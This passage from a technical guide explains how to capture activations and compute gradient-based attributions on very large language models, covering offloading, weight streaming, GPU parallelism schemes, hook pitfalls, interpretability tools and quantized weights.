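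Non-reentrant mode causes a different problem for the many scripts that store activations in a dictionary with a line such as `cache[name] = x`. The second run overwrites each entry with a recomputed tensor. The score doesn't depend on this new tensor, so its `.grad` stays empty, and the script has lost its reference to the original, which did receive a gradient. The recomputed tensor also has its own graph, and storing the tensor keeps that graph's saved tensors in memory. If this happens in every layer, the script can store most of the 117 GB again. A capturing hook should therefore store an activation only if the dictionary has no entry for it yet.

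PyTorch clears each recomputed tensor as soon as the gradient calculation has used it, even with `retain_graph=True`, so a method that needs many backward passes must repeat the recomputation in each one. The `GraphExecGroup` context manager lets several backward calls share one recomputation, but only if they cover separate parts of the graph, so it doesn't help with several scores that depend on the same layers.

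### Offloading activations

If the saved tensors are moved to CPU memory instead, the model runs forward only once, so hooks behave as usual. The 117 GB for Llama is a small part of the 2 TB or more in a typical server. The difficulty is transfer speed, because each layer produces new tensors while the previous layer's are still being copied.

Bessonov, Rowell and colleagues, in *Tools of the Trade*, describe how the AI company Poolside and NVIDIA tested this on Grace Blackwell hardware, which joins a CPU and two GPUs with a fast link called NVLink-C2C. They give a simple condition for offloading to keep up:

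bytes saved by a layer / link speed < time the next layer takes to run forward

If the condition fails, transfers pile up and the GPU eventually has to wait. The measured bandwidth from GPU to CPU was 185 GB/s, about three times the 64 GB/s of PCIe Gen5.

Bessonov and colleagues tested offloading by training 8 of the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-3A, a small MoE model, on four GPUs. Each layer's feed-forward block stored 3.7 GB of activations, which took 20 milliseconds to transfer, slightly less than the 22.5 milliseconds the next layer took to run. Compared with checkpointing, offloading shortened the backward pass by 7 to 8% on average and the whole training step by 4.3%. They project 6 to 13% higher throughput for the full 48 layers, where fixed overhead such as the output matrix matters less. The upper end looks optimistic because the 13% comes from the middle layers' backward passes alone,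 and the forward pass, which is part of every step, got no faster.

Offloading used 3.6 GB more memory at its peak than checkpointing, because one layer's tensors are always in transit. Fragmentation widened the gap, and the GPU reserved 161 GB instead of 131 GB. Bessonov and colleagues expect fixed buffers to solve this, but without them a run near the memory limit could fail.

They also write that PCIe Gen5 is too slow for "any model of interest". Tao and colleagues tried offloading activations and gave it up because of PCIe. But *Kimi K2* describes a trillion-parameter training run that offloaded activations over PCIe. Moonshot recomputed the tensors that took little compute, compressed some others to FP8, then sent the rest to CPU memory while the GPUs worked on other batches. The extra PCIe traffic may slightly affect the exchange of tokens between experts, but in Moonshot's tests that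 exchange still overlapped fully with computation.

Model width explains part of the disagreement. A layer's computation grows roughly with the square of its width, but the size of its saved tensors grows only linearly, so wider layers allow more time to transfer each byte. For the standard prompt, a Llama layer with frozen weights saves 0.93 GB, which takes 15 milliseconds to transfer at 64 GB/s. One GPU running at 500 trillion operations per second needs 26 milliseconds to compute the layer, so the PCIe transfer can finish within that time.

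If eight GPUs split every layer between them, however, each layer takes only 3.3 milliseconds, and all eight GPUs write to the same CPU memory. Yuan and colleagues put that memory's speed at about 200 GB/s, so writing 0.93 GB takes 4.7 milliseconds. A backlog would build up, but it would add less than a second for a single prompt.

PyTorch's `save_on_cpu` context manager moves saved tensors to CPU memory without any changes to the model. It is unsuitable here because linear layers save references to their weights for the backward pass, and `save_on_cpu` copies those weights too. For Llama, this means moving another 812 GB in each direction. A custom version built on `saved_tensors_hooks` should skip every tensor that shares storage with a weight.

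Offloading and recomputation can also be combined. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026), a paper on training MoE models with over 10,000 GPUs, recommends choosing between them for each operation. It offloads the results of matrix multiplications, which take a lot of computation to repeat, and recomputes norms because that is faster than moving their results. One can also checkpoint every layer and offload only the layer inputs. For a prompt of 131,072 tokens, Llama's layer inputs take 541 GB of CPU memory, and the GPUs need about 60 GB for the saved tensors of one layer. Without either method, the GPUs would need 7.5 TB for the saved tensors of all layers.

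### Keeping the weights in CPU memory

Weights can stay in CPU memory too, with each layer's weights copied to the GPU just before the layer runs. Yuan and colleagues' system MegaTrain trains models this way on one GPU. It keeps all weights, gradients and optimizer state in CPU memory, and the GPU holds only the layers it is working on.

MegaTrain keeps two weight buffers on the GPU. While the GPU computes one layer from the first buffer, MegaTrain copies the next layer's weights into the second and moves gradients to CPU memory. It stores all of a layer's data in one contiguous block because a single large copy uses the link between CPU and GPU more efficiently than many small ones.

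PyTorch's normal graph interferes with this because it keeps references to every layer's weights until the backward pass ends. MegaTrain replaces the graph with reusable templates, which contain a layer's operations but no weights, and connects them to whatever weights are in the buffer. It stores a checkpoint every few layers. In the backward pass, it sends a segment's weights to the GPU once in forward order to recompute the activations and again in reverse order to calculate the gradients. Including the forward pass, the weights are sent to the GPU three times per training step.

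With one H200 and 1.5 TB of CPU memory, Yuan and colleagues trained models of up to 120 billion parameters. The largest was GPT-OSS-120B, an MoE model. At 12 bytes per parameter, its training state takes 1,440 GB, which nearly filled the CPU memory. In other tests, with smaller models on a GH200, removing the second buffer reduced the speed by 31%. Increasing the depth from 28 to 180 layers reduced the speed by a fifth, while GPU memory for the model stayed at 3.83 GB.

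### How long streaming takes for one attribution run

Frozen weights need only 2 bytes per parameter in CPU memory, so the 1.5 TB server that trained a 120-billion-parameter model could hold all 812 GB of Llama 3.1 405B. If every layer is its own checkpoint segment, its weights have to be copied to the GPU only twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass. The backward pass calculates a layer's gradients right after recomputing its activations, so both steps can use the same copy. Segments of three layers would save some activation memory, but would require either copying weights a third time or larger buffers.

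| Link and speed in one direction | One pass over 812 GB | Forward and backward |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe Gen4, 26 GB/s achieved by MegaTrain | 31 s | 62 s |
| PCIe Gen5, 64 GB/s rated | 13 s | 25 s |
| NVLink-C2C, 185 GB/s measured by Poolside | 4.4 s | 8.8 s |

The last row is hypothetical for BF16 weights because they would not fit in a Grace CPU's 480 GB of memory. The FP8 weights, at 406 GB, would fit and take half the time.

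This requires only about 26 GB of GPU memory before workspace and logits: 12.8 GB for two 6.4 GB layer buffers, 4.2 GB for the output matrix and 9.4 GB for the checkpointed activations. A simple version in PyTorch needs no special system, because if the checkpointed function copies the layer's weights to the GPU, the recomputation copies them again automatically. The GPU then waits for each copy unless the researcher adds a second buffer.

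For one standard prompt on PCIe Gen5, the GPU spends most of the 25 seconds waiting, since the forward pass, recomputation and backward pass need only about 10 seconds of computation. The transfer takes the same time for any number of tokens, so batching prompts uses the GPU better. Computing a layer forward takes as long as transferring its BF16 weights at

tokens = operations per second / bytes per second = 500 trillion / 64 billion ≈ 7,800

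Four standard prompts come to 8,192 tokens. They take about 40 seconds together, or 10 seconds each.

At that rate, 100 prompts take 17 minutes, which is acceptable for most attribution work and for testing code before booking a larger machine. Ten thousand prompts take 28 hours. Streaming is least suitable for generating text, because each new token requires a full pass over the weights. At 13 seconds per token, a 500-token answer would take 1.8 hours.

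This method works poorly for MoE models. Kimi K2 with 4-bit experts takes 590 GB, so sending its weights over PCIe Gen5 takes 9 seconds per pass, while the computation for 2,048 tokens takes 0.3 seconds. The two times would be equal at about 71,000 tokens. Sending only the experts that a prompt uses saves little, since a 2,048-token prompt uses nearly all of them.

If a group of GPUs is slightly too small to hold all the weights, it can keep most of them and stream the rest from CPU memory. Llama's BF16 weights need seven H200s if a tenth of their memory stays free. Four H200s could store 440 GB, at 110 GB each, and leave 372 GB in CPU memory. Streaming that remainder at 200 GB/s, the limit set by the CPU memory, adds about 1.9 seconds to each pass.

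## Splitting the model across GPUs

With enough GPUs, all the weights can stay in GPU memory, so the script no longer has to stream them from the CPU. Llama 3.1 405B in BF16, for example, fits on eight H200s. Software can split the model across the GPUs in several ways, and the choice affects speed, the memory each GPU needs for saved tensors, and whether a hook receives a whole activation or only part of one.

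| Scheme | Each GPU holds | Copied on every GPU | GPUs exchange | A hook sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | consecutive whole layers | nothing | the residual stream, once per boundary | complete tensors, on one GPU |
| Tensor | some heads and neurons of every layer | the residual stream and the norms' inputs | partial results, twice per layer | slices inside a layer, complete tensors after the GPUs add their results |
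| Tensor with sequence parallelism | the same, but only some tokens of the residual stream | almost nothing | the same amount of data | complete residual vectors for some of the tokens |
| Expert | some experts of every MoE layer | often the attention weights | token vectors, to the experts and back | the tokens routed to an expert, from all GPUs |
| Fully sharded | a fraction of every weight | one or two whole layers at a time | weights, before each layer runs | complete tensors for that GPU's own prompts |

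### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a group of consecutive layers. Llama's 126 layers don't divide evenly among eight GPUs, so six get 16 layers and two get 15. The first and last GPUs should get the smaller groups because the first also holds the input matrix and the last holds the output matrix, at 4.2 GB each. vLLM recommends pipeline parallelism when a model can't be divided evenly among the GPUs.

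Only the residual stream has to move between GPUs. For the standard prompt it takes up 67 MB, which an H200 can send over NVLink in 0.15 milliseconds at the one-way speed of 450 GB/s. All seven transfers together take about a millisecond.

Each layer runs as it would on a single GPU, so hooks written for a small model usually work unchanged. The main exception is a hook that adds or patches in a vector, because the vector has to be on the same GPU as the layer. The guide to NNsight, a library for reading and changing activations, lists putting the vector on a different GPU as a common mistake.

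The disadvantage is that with a single prompt, each GPU has to wait for the one before it, so only one of the eight is working at any moment. A forward pass therefore takes 3.3 seconds at the assumed 500 trillion operations per second, the same as on one GPU with enough memory. Software can reduce the waiting by sending several small batches, called microbatches, through the pipeline one after another. In a forward-only run with n equal microbatches, each of the eight GPUs is busy for n / (n + 7) of the time, or 82% with 32 microbatches.

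Gradients make this expensive, because a GPU has to keep a microbatch's saved tensors until the backward pass returns to it. In the usual training schedule, as Korthikanti and colleagues explain, the first of p GPUs holds p microbatches at once. With L layers in the model, it stores

p × (L / p) = L layers' worth of saved tensors

Adding GPUs to the pipeline therefore doesn't reduce the first GPU's activation memory. Another schedule gives each GPU m shorter groups of layers, which reduces idle time but multiplies the first GPU's activation memory by 1 + (p − 1) / (p·m). With p = 8 GPUs and m = 3 groups each, the first GPU stores 29% more.

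An attribution run with a single batch doesn't have this problem. Each GPU saves tensors only for its own layers, at most 16 × 0.93 = 14.9 GB for the standard prompt. Keeping all eight GPUs busy with eight prompts would require 8 × 14.0 = 112 GB of saved tensors on the first GPU, which already holds 100 GB of weights. Checkpointing every layer would reduce the 112 GB to about 9 GB.

### Tensor parallelism

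Tensor parallelism divides every layer among all the GPUs. For Llama, each of eight GPUs gets 16 query heads, one key-value head and 6,656 of the 53,248 feed-forward neurons. GPU i holds the parts of W_gate and W_up that produce its neurons and the part of W_down that reads them:

a_i = SiLU(W_gate,i·x) ⊙ (W_up,i·x)

FFN(x) = W_down,1·a_1 + W_down,2·a_2 + … + W_down,8·a_8

Every GPU needs the complete input x, but it can compute its own term of the sum without communicating with the other GPUs. An operation called all-reduce then adds the eight terms and gives every GPU the total. Attention works the same way, with each GPU multiplying its heads' outputs by its part of the output projection matrix. A forward pass therefore needs two all-reduces per layer.

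All eight GPUs work at once, so the computation for the standard prompt takes 0.4 seconds instead of 3.3. By the formula that Shyam and colleagues give, each GPU sends

4 × 2,048 × 16,384 × 2 bytes × 7/8 = 235 MB per layer

or 29.6 GB for the whole forward pass. On NVLink this takes 0.07 seconds. Between servers it would take much longer. The cluster that Shyam and colleagues used has a 400-gigabit network card for each GPU, and at that speed, 50 GB/s, the transfers would take 0.6 seconds, longer than the computation. The common practice, according to vLLM, is therefore to use tensor parallelism within a server and pipeline parallelism between servers.

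Tensor parallelism divides the weights almost perfectly, but not the saved tensors. For a GPT-3-style layer in training, with the attention proportions recomputed, Korthikanti and colleagues give

saved bytes per layer on each GPU = s·b·h·(10 + 24/t)

where t is the number of GPUs that share the layer. The 24 covers the queries, keys, values, head outputs and everything inside the feed-forward block, which the GPUs divide. The 10 covers tensors that every GPU stores in full: the inputs of the two norms (4), their outputs, which feed the linear layers (4), and two dropout masks (2). With eight GPUs, the coefficient is 10 + 3 = 13, and more than three quarters of each GPU's total duplicates what the others hold. An even division would give 34/8 = 4.25.

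Freezing the weights removes much of the duplication. Llama has no dropout, and frozen linear layers don't save their inputs, so only the norms' inputs remain in the first term:

s·b·h·(4 + 23.75/t)

For eight GPUs and the standard prompt, this gives 114,176 bytes per token and layer, or 29.5 GB per GPU over 126 layers. Together, the GPUs use 236 GB to store 117 GB of distinct values. With trainable weights, the coefficient is 8 + 30.25/t, and each GPU needs 49.8 GB in addition to 101.5 GB of weights. The total exceeds an H200's memory, so a script that doesn't freeze the weights runs out of memory during the forward pass.

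For Kimi K2, the memory per GPU also doubles, from 3.5 GB with an even division to 7.1 GB, if every GPU keeps its own copy of the compressed attention vectors.

Published cost models often simplify how tensor parallelism divides saved tensors among GPUs. Shyam and colleagues count the tensors as undivided, which would mean 117 GB per GPU for Llama. Mehta (2026), in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, counts them as fully divided, which would mean 14.7 GB. The real figure is 29.5 GB because some of the tensors are duplicated, so a memory estimate should include those separately.

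### Hooks on slices and partial sums

Inside a layer, a hook can access only the heads or neurons on its own GPU. Counting from 0, head 40 is on the third GPU, where it has index 8, and neuron 20,000 is on the fourth, where it has index 32. A hook that edits head 40 should therefore act only on the third GPU. To save all the neurons, the script has to collect a slice from each of the eight GPUs. Inference servers often merge W_gate and W_up into one matrix, so each GPU outputs its gate slice followed by its up slice. Joining the eight outputs end to end would alternate gate and up slices, so the script has to separate the two within each output before joining them.

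The output of W_down or of the final attention matrix is easier to misread. Before the all-reduce, each GPU holds only one term of the sum, which covers an eighth of the neurons or heads. This partial sum has the full width of 16,384, so you can't tell from its shape that it is incomplete. The table shows how the total changes when a hook edits the partial sum, where v is any vector and c is a number.

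| Intended edit | Before the all-reduce, on all eight GPUs | Before the all-reduce, on one GPU | After the all-reduce, on all eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add v | adds 8v | correct | correct |
| Replace with v | gives 8v | gives v plus seven partial sums | correct |
| Set to zero | correct | removes one partial sum | correct |
| Multiply by c | correct | scales one partial sum | correct |

Activation patching before the all-reduce can still work if each GPU saves its own partial sum in the first run and restores it in the second, because the eight restored terms add up to the right total. Analyzing a single partial sum is still wrong, because its length, direction and probe score depend on how the software happened to distribute the heads and neurons.

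After the all-reduce, every GPU has a complete copy of the vector, and a hook has to make the same edit to every copy. If it edits only one, that GPU's heads and neurons use the edited residual stream while those on the other GPUs use the original. Later all-reduces add the same update to every copy, so they don't remove the difference. A hook that adds random noise has to use the same random numbers on every GPU.

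The all-reduce is often part of the linear layer, so a hook on that layer's output captures the full sum. Some serving software postpones the all-reduce to combine it with the next norm, and the same hook then captures only a partial sum. A quick test is to compare the captured tensor across two GPUs, since the copies match only if the sum is complete. Goodfire avoids the problem by capturing just after the all-reduce.

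Complete copies also waste memory if every GPU saves one. Capturing the residual stream at every layer takes 8.5 GB for the standard prompt, so eight processes running the same hook store 68 GB. vLLM-Lens, a plugin that adds hooks to vLLM, captures the residual stream on only one GPU in each tensor-parallel group but applies edits on all of them, according to its documentation, *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*.

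### Sequence parallelism

The duplicated tensors come from operations that process each token separately, such as norms. Korthikanti and colleagues' form of sequence parallelism divides the tokens among the GPUs for these operations. With eight GPUs, each normalizes 256 of the 2,048 tokens and stores only those.

Attention and the feed-forward block still need every token, so the GPUs switch between the two arrangements twice in each layer:

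1. Before the linear layers, an all-gather gives every GPU the normalized vectors of all the tokens.
2. Each GPU computes its heads or neurons for all the tokens, as in ordinary tensor parallelism.
3. A reduce-scatter adds the partial sums but gives each GPU the totals for only its own 256 tokens.

An all-reduce normally consists of a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather, so the method moves no more data than before. The formula for saved tensors becomes s·b·h·34/t, which means they are divided evenly across the GPUs. For Llama with frozen weights, memory per GPU falls from 29.5 to 14.7 GB. In the paper's test of one layer, the forward pass took 7.2 milliseconds instead of 7.7 because the GPUs no longer repeated each other's norms.

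A hook on the residual stream now receives complete vectors, but only for some tokens. Counting from 0, position 1,900 is row 108 on the eighth GPU. A hook that edits row 1,900 fails because no GPU has that many rows, and a hook that edits the last row changes eight different tokens, one on each GPU.

Shyam and colleagues use "sequence parallelism" for a different scheme, which divides the tokens throughout the model and copies all the weights to every GPU. This doesn't work for a model whose weights don't fit on one GPU. Their own method divides both the weights and the tokens among the GPUs, and sends the weights between GPUs during the run. In tests with 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, it used the least memory of the methods they measured, though at 16,000 tokens it used only slightly less than tensor parallelism (31.0 GB against 31.5 GB). By their formula, it sends less data than tensor parallelism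 in a forward pass of Llama 3.1 405B only when there are more than about 50,000 tokens.

### Expert parallelism

Expert parallelism places different experts of an MoE layer on different GPUs. With eight GPUs, each holds 48 of Kimi K2's 384 routed experts in every MoE layer, which take 539 / 8 = 67 GB per GPU in 4-bit form. The model's dimensions give about 11.7 billion other weights: 6.2 billion in attention, 2.6 billion in the shared experts, 2.3 billion in the input and output matrices and 0.6 billion in the dense layer and routers. These take 23 GB in BF16, less than the 51 GB implied by the published total of 1.04 trillion parameters. Dividing them across the GPUs as well brings the total to 70 GB per GPU. Servers often copy the attention weights to every GPU instead, so that each can handle attention for its own requests. Copying all 23 GB would raise the total to 91 GB per GPU.

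When the router has chosen a token's eight experts, the software sends the token's vector to the GPUs that hold them. Those GPUs send the experts' outputs back to the token's original GPU, which computes their sum, weighted by the routing weights. If the router chose evenly among the experts, each token would need experts on an average of 5.3 of the eight GPUs.

The memory each GPU needs for saved tensors depends on how the router distributes the prompt's tokens. Each routed choice requires saving 3 × 2,048 × 2 = 12,288 bytes with frozen weights. An even division gives each GPU 2,048 choices per layer, which take 1.5 GB over 60 layers. If the router sent every token only to experts on one GPU, that GPU would need eight times as much, or 12 GB. Real routers are much less uneven than this, but one GPU can still run out of memory while the others have room, so memory plans should be based on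 the fullest GPU.

A hook on an expert receives only the tokens routed to that expert, in whatever order the software gathered them. The script needs the routing indices to match each row to its position in the prompt. Many fast kernels run all the experts on a GPU as one operation, so there is no separate expert to attach a hook to. The layer's output is complete only after the experts' results have returned.

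### Fully sharded weights

ZeRO-3 and PyTorch's FSDP (Fully Sharded Data Parallel) store a fraction of every weight on each GPU. Before a layer runs, the GPUs exchange their fractions so that each one briefly has the whole layer, then discard the borrowed parts. Mehta gives the memory per GPU for N GPUs as

weights / N + one gathered layer

and notes that gathering the next layer in advance takes room for two. For Llama on eight GPUs, this comes to 101.5 + 2 × 6.4 = 114 GB.

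Each GPU stores part of the model but runs the whole model on its own prompts. Hooks therefore receive complete tensors, as on a single GPU, but each GPU must store all the tensors saved for its prompt's backward pass. These take up 117 GB, which doesn't fit beside the weights on an H200. Checkpointing every layer reduces them to 9.4 GB, which brings the total per GPU to 124 GB and lets eight GPUs process eight prompts at once. With only one prompt, the other seven GPUs only provide storage.

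To gather the weights, each GPU receives 7/8 × 812 = 710 GB in every pass. Over NVLink this takes at least 1.6 seconds, about half the time each GPU needs to compute its own forward pass, so transfers can overlap with computation. At 50 GB/s between servers it would take 14 seconds, and the GPUs would be idle most of the time.

All the GPUs have to run the same layers in the same order. If one runs out of prompts or a hook ends its forward pass early, the others wait indefinitely for its share of the weights. Tensor parallelism can stall in the same way, because every GPU has to take part in an all-reduce. Under both schemes, a script that reads a weight matrix directly, for instance to multiply a head's output by its slice of the attention output matrix, may get only the part stored on its own GPU.

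### What the backward pass adds

A backward pass has to reverse every exchange between GPUs. In tensor parallelism, each GPU can calculate only the part of the activation gradient that comes through its own heads or neurons. For a linear layer that t GPUs share, the complete gradient is a sum:

g_x = W_1ᵀ·g_1 + W_2ᵀ·g_2 + … + W_tᵀ·g_t

The GPUs therefore need an all-reduce in the backward pass where x enters the attention or feed-forward block, although they exchange nothing there in the forward pass. At the block's exit, they need an all-reduce in the forward pass to add their partial sums, but none in the backward pass, because every GPU already has the full gradient of the block's output. With sequence parallelism, an all-gather in the forward pass becomes a reduce-scatter in the backward pass, and vice versa.

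Code written only for inference lacks the all-reduce at the entrance. If PyTorch can still run the backward pass, each GPU gets a plausible-looking gradient that includes only its own heads and neurons. Adding the gradients at the exit as well is the opposite mistake, and with eight GPUs it multiplies everything that passes back through the block by eight. Comparing a small model's gradients on one GPU and on two reveals both errors. Even in correct code, a hook attached between the entrance and the first linear layer can capture an incomplete gradient.

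The backward pass doubles the traffic between GPUs under tensor parallelism, from 29.6 to 59 GB per GPU for Llama's standard prompt. Checkpointing every layer repeats the forward exchanges, which adds another 50% to that total according to the formulas of Shyam and colleagues.

Pipeline parallelism is easier if one Python process controls all the GPUs, because PyTorch then includes copies between GPUs in the graph it uses for backpropagation. A model that spans several servers needs several processes, and a plain send and receive between them breaks the graph. The software then has to send the gradient back explicitly and use it to start the backward pass through the preceding group of layers. Fully sharded models have to gather the weights again for the backward pass, but if the weights are frozen, there are no parameter gradients to exchange.

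Inference servers generally provide none of this. According to *Distributed Execution, Parallelism & KV Cache Transfer*, a walkthrough of vLLM's source code, vLLM registers its all-reduce with a forward version and a version that only works out shapes, but no backward version. Many of a server's fast kernels also lack a backward version. Servers are therefore suitable for capturing activations, patching and steering (adding a vector to the residual stream to change the model's behavior), but not for gradient-based attribution.

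### Llama 3.1 405B on eight H200s

The table gives the calculated memory per GPU for frozen BF16 weights and one standard prompt. The score uses a single position, so the logits take negligible memory. In the fully sharded row, each GPU has one prompt.

| Split | Weights | Saved tensors | Total | Total with every layer checkpointed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, GPU with 16 layers | 102.0 GB | 14.9 GB | 117 GB | 104 GB |
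| Pipeline, first or last GPU | 99.8 GB | 14.0 GB | 114 GB | 102 GB |
| Tensor | 101.5 GB | 29.5 GB | 131 GB | 110 GB |
| Tensor with sequence parallelism | 101.5 GB | 14.7 GB | 116 GB | 103 GB |
| Fully sharded | 114.2 GB | 117.3 GB | 232 GB | 124 GB |

Leaving a tenth of each H200 free gives a limit of 127 GB. The pipeline split stays under this limit without further measures. Plain tensor parallelism exceeds it by 4 GB and might still run, but it leaves only 10 GB for workspace, captures and fragmentation. Checkpointing helps tensor parallelism less than it helps the pipeline split, because with tensor parallelism every GPU keeps its own copy of all 126 layer inputs.

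The pipeline is simpler than tensor parallelism but slower. A forward and a backward pass for one prompt take about 6.6 seconds with the pipeline and about 1 second with tensor parallelism, including communication. For 1,000 prompts, the totals are 1.8 hours and 16 minutes. These times are calculated, and real runs are slower. The pipeline is still often the better choice for a few hundred prompts because its hooks need little checking.

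Starting the graph at a later layer saves memory on every GPU under tensor parallelism, but not on the last GPU under the pipeline split. If the graph starts after layer 100, the total for saved tensors falls from 117 to 24 GB. Under tensor parallelism, the amount per GPU falls from 29.5 to 6.1 GB. Under the pipeline split, the last GPU still records all 15 of its layers and stores the same 14.0 GB. Freeing memory there requires giving the last GPUs fewer layers, which most loaders allow through a custom assignment.

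### Tools for hooks and gradients

No tool in the table combines all the forms of parallelism with ready-made hooks and gradients.

| Tool | Ways to split a model | Hook sites | Activation gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers | whole layers or tensor | any PyTorch module | yes with whole layers; needs checking with a tensor split |
| NNsight | those of the model it wraps | any module, and operations inside it | yes with Transformers models |
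| TransformerLens 3 | whole layers | named points, including attention proportions | yes |
| vLLM-Lens | tensor, pipeline, expert, data | residual stream | no |
| Training frameworks | all of the above and fully sharded | any module, with hand-written hooks | yes |

Hugging Face's Transformers library, which provides the PyTorch code for most open-weight models, is the simplest place to start. Setting `device_map="auto"` spreads whole layers over the available GPUs in one process, so ordinary hooks and gradients work. If the GPUs are too small, it places the remaining layers in CPU memory, which can make a run unexpectedly slow. The library also supports tensor parallelism, using a plan for each model that specifies which matrices the GPUs split by columns or rows, which modules they copy and which outputs they gather (Hugging Face, *Distributed inference*, 2025). The plan therefore determines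 whether a hook receives a slice or a complete tensor.

NNsight makes experiments on such models more convenient to write. The researcher writes ordinary Python that reads or edits internal values, and the library runs it at the right points in the forward pass. Version 0.8.4, from November 2026, can wrap any PyTorch model and has special support for Transformers and vLLM. It can read an activation's gradient inside a block that runs the backward pass. According to the library's April guide, a script has to request activations in forward order and gradients in reverse order, so the gradient at layer 110 comes before the one at layer 10. The guide also describes how to hook individual operations inside a module, such as the call that computes attention. The vLLM wrapper is faster for forward passes but can't run backward passes, because vLLM doesn't support them.

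NNsight can also send an experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that keeps large models loaded, so the researcher needs no GPUs. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues) describes how the service splits Llama 3.1 405B by tensor parallelism, runs the experiment's code on all the parts and gathers the results. The available models change, and NNsight has a command to list them.

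TransformerLens gives the same names to the same points in different models, so experiments are easy to reuse. Version 3.0, announced in April, supports 48 architectures (TransformerLens, 2026). Its hooks provide attention scores and proportions for every pair of tokens, which take up additional memory. The documentation on multiple GPUs is inconsistent. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the new loader has no `n_devices` option and the approach to multi-GPU loading is "still being worked out", but the reference page *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* lists `n_devices`, `device_map` and `max_memory` for the same function. The reference page also gives FP32 as the default number format. FP32 would double the weights of Llama 3.1 405B to 1,623 GB, so a researcher has to request BF16 explicitly.

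For gradients at a larger scale, the remaining option is a training framework. Megatron Core and FSDP already contain the exchanges between GPUs that a correct backward pass needs. The *v0.7 release* (2026) of verl, a reinforcement learning framework, describes its support for both as ready for production. The framework also supports LoRA, which trains small added matrices while the original weights stay frozen. This is close to what attribution needs, because both require gradients to flow through frozen layers. The researcher still has to replace the training loss with a score, remove the optimizer and write hooks that account for slices and partial sums.

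### vLLM-Lens and its benchmarks

vLLM-Lens, which Alan Cooney developed, is aimed at experiments that read or steer the residual stream of very large models. A vLLM batch mixes tokens from many requests, so vLLM-Lens uses the server's own records to find each request's tokens and applies a hook only to those. It then compresses the captured activations without loss and keeps them in CPU memory until the request finishes. Other hook sites require changes to its source code, and the documentation itself suggests NNsight or TransformerLens for more flexibility.

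The developers of vLLM-Lens compared it with three alternatives on a single GPU. Each tool used OPT-30B, an older 30-billion-parameter model, to generate 1,000 completions for prompts from the Alpaca dataset, and captured the residual stream at one layer for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as plain Transformers, 10.6 times as fast as NNsight's vLLM version and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without capture, so most of its advantage over Transformers and TransformerLens comes from vLLM.

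The developers note that they tuned vLLM-Lens on the test cluster but ran the other tools mostly with default settings, apart from searching for a batch size that fit in memory. They tested NNsight 0.6.3. A development version they tried later was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU but still 1.9 times slower on four. They did not test NNsight's remote service. However, they expect vLLM-Lens to have a larger advantage in realistic audits, where different requests in one batch need different hooks.

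A second test used servers with four H100s each. The task was to run three lie-detection probes on 371 samples from a role-playing dataset.

| Model | Total parameters | GPUs | Split | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | tensor | 1:58 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 4 | tensor | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | tensor within servers, pipeline between | 3:22 |
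| GLM-5, FP8 | 745 billion | 20 | tensor within servers, pipeline between | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | tensor within servers, pipeline between | 4:26 |

The time for Kimi K2.5 is 0.7 seconds per sample on 16 GPUs. The times don't measure how well the method scales, because both the model and the number of GPUs change from row to row. The test also doesn't include a competing tool. The developers couldn't run NNsight's vLLM version on several servers, because it ran out of memory with more than 100 samples even on small models.

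## Running hooks and gradients on quantized weights

Storing the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces the total memory needed for a backward pass over one standard prompt from 929 GB to 345 GB. The software usually expands the weights to 16-bit numbers for each multiplication, so everything else keeps its BF16 size. Saved tensors therefore rise from 13% of the total to 34%. If a tenth of GPU memory is left free, the pass fits on three H200s with 4-bit weights, compared with eight for 16-bit weights.

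Gradients pass through 4-bit weights without any special mathematics, but many fast kernels have no backward pass, and the results can differ from those of the original model.

Some inference software also rounds activations. Feng and Bertoncini run Kimi K3's experts with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations (W4A8), while attention stays in BF16. A hook on the residual stream still captures 16-bit numbers, but the experts use a copy rounded to 8 bits.

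### Formats and scale factors

The simplest way to quantize a group of weights W is rounding to the nearest code. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, gives the formula, which in simplified form is

s = max|W| / q_max

Ŵ = s · round(W / s)

Here, s is the group's scale factor, Ŵ is the approximate weight and q_max is the largest code, which is 7 for signed 4-bit integers. If the largest weight in a group is 0.07, the scale is 0.01 and a weight of 0.034 becomes 0.03. If the same group also contains a weight of 0.7, the scale rises to 0.1 and 0.034 becomes 0. Smaller groups limit the rounding error that such outliers cause but need more scale factors.

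| Format | Values before scaling | Scale factors | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 256 evenly spaced integers | usually one per row | just over 8 |
| FP8 | floating-point numbers with 3 fraction bits | often one per block of 128 × 128 | just over 8 |
| INT4 | 16 evenly spaced integers | in K2 Thinking, 16 bits per group of 32 | 4.5 |
| NF4 | 16 levels, closest together near zero | one per group of 64 | 4.1 to 4.5 |
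| MXFP4 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign | 8 bits per group of 32 | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | the same as MXFP4 | 8 bits per group of 16, plus 32 bits per matrix | 4.5 |

NF4 suits weights that follow a bell curve, since most of them lie near zero. The NVFP4 row follows the layout that the hosting company FriendliAI describes for a compressed Kimi K2.5. The INT4 row matches the published file size. K2's routed experts take 571 GB at 4.5 bits per weight and the other weights take 23 GB in BF16, which adds up to the 594 GB given in *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*.

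### Trained for 4 bits or compressed afterwards

A 4-bit Llama 3.1 405B approximates a model that Meta released in BF16. Moonshot, by contrast, prepared Kimi K2 Thinking for INT4 with quantization-aware training, according to NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*. This method keeps full-precision weights during training but simulates low-precision arithmetic, so the model learns weights that still work after rounding. Moonshot released the 4-bit weights, and a BF16 copy expanded from them takes 3.5 times as much memory and is no more accurate.

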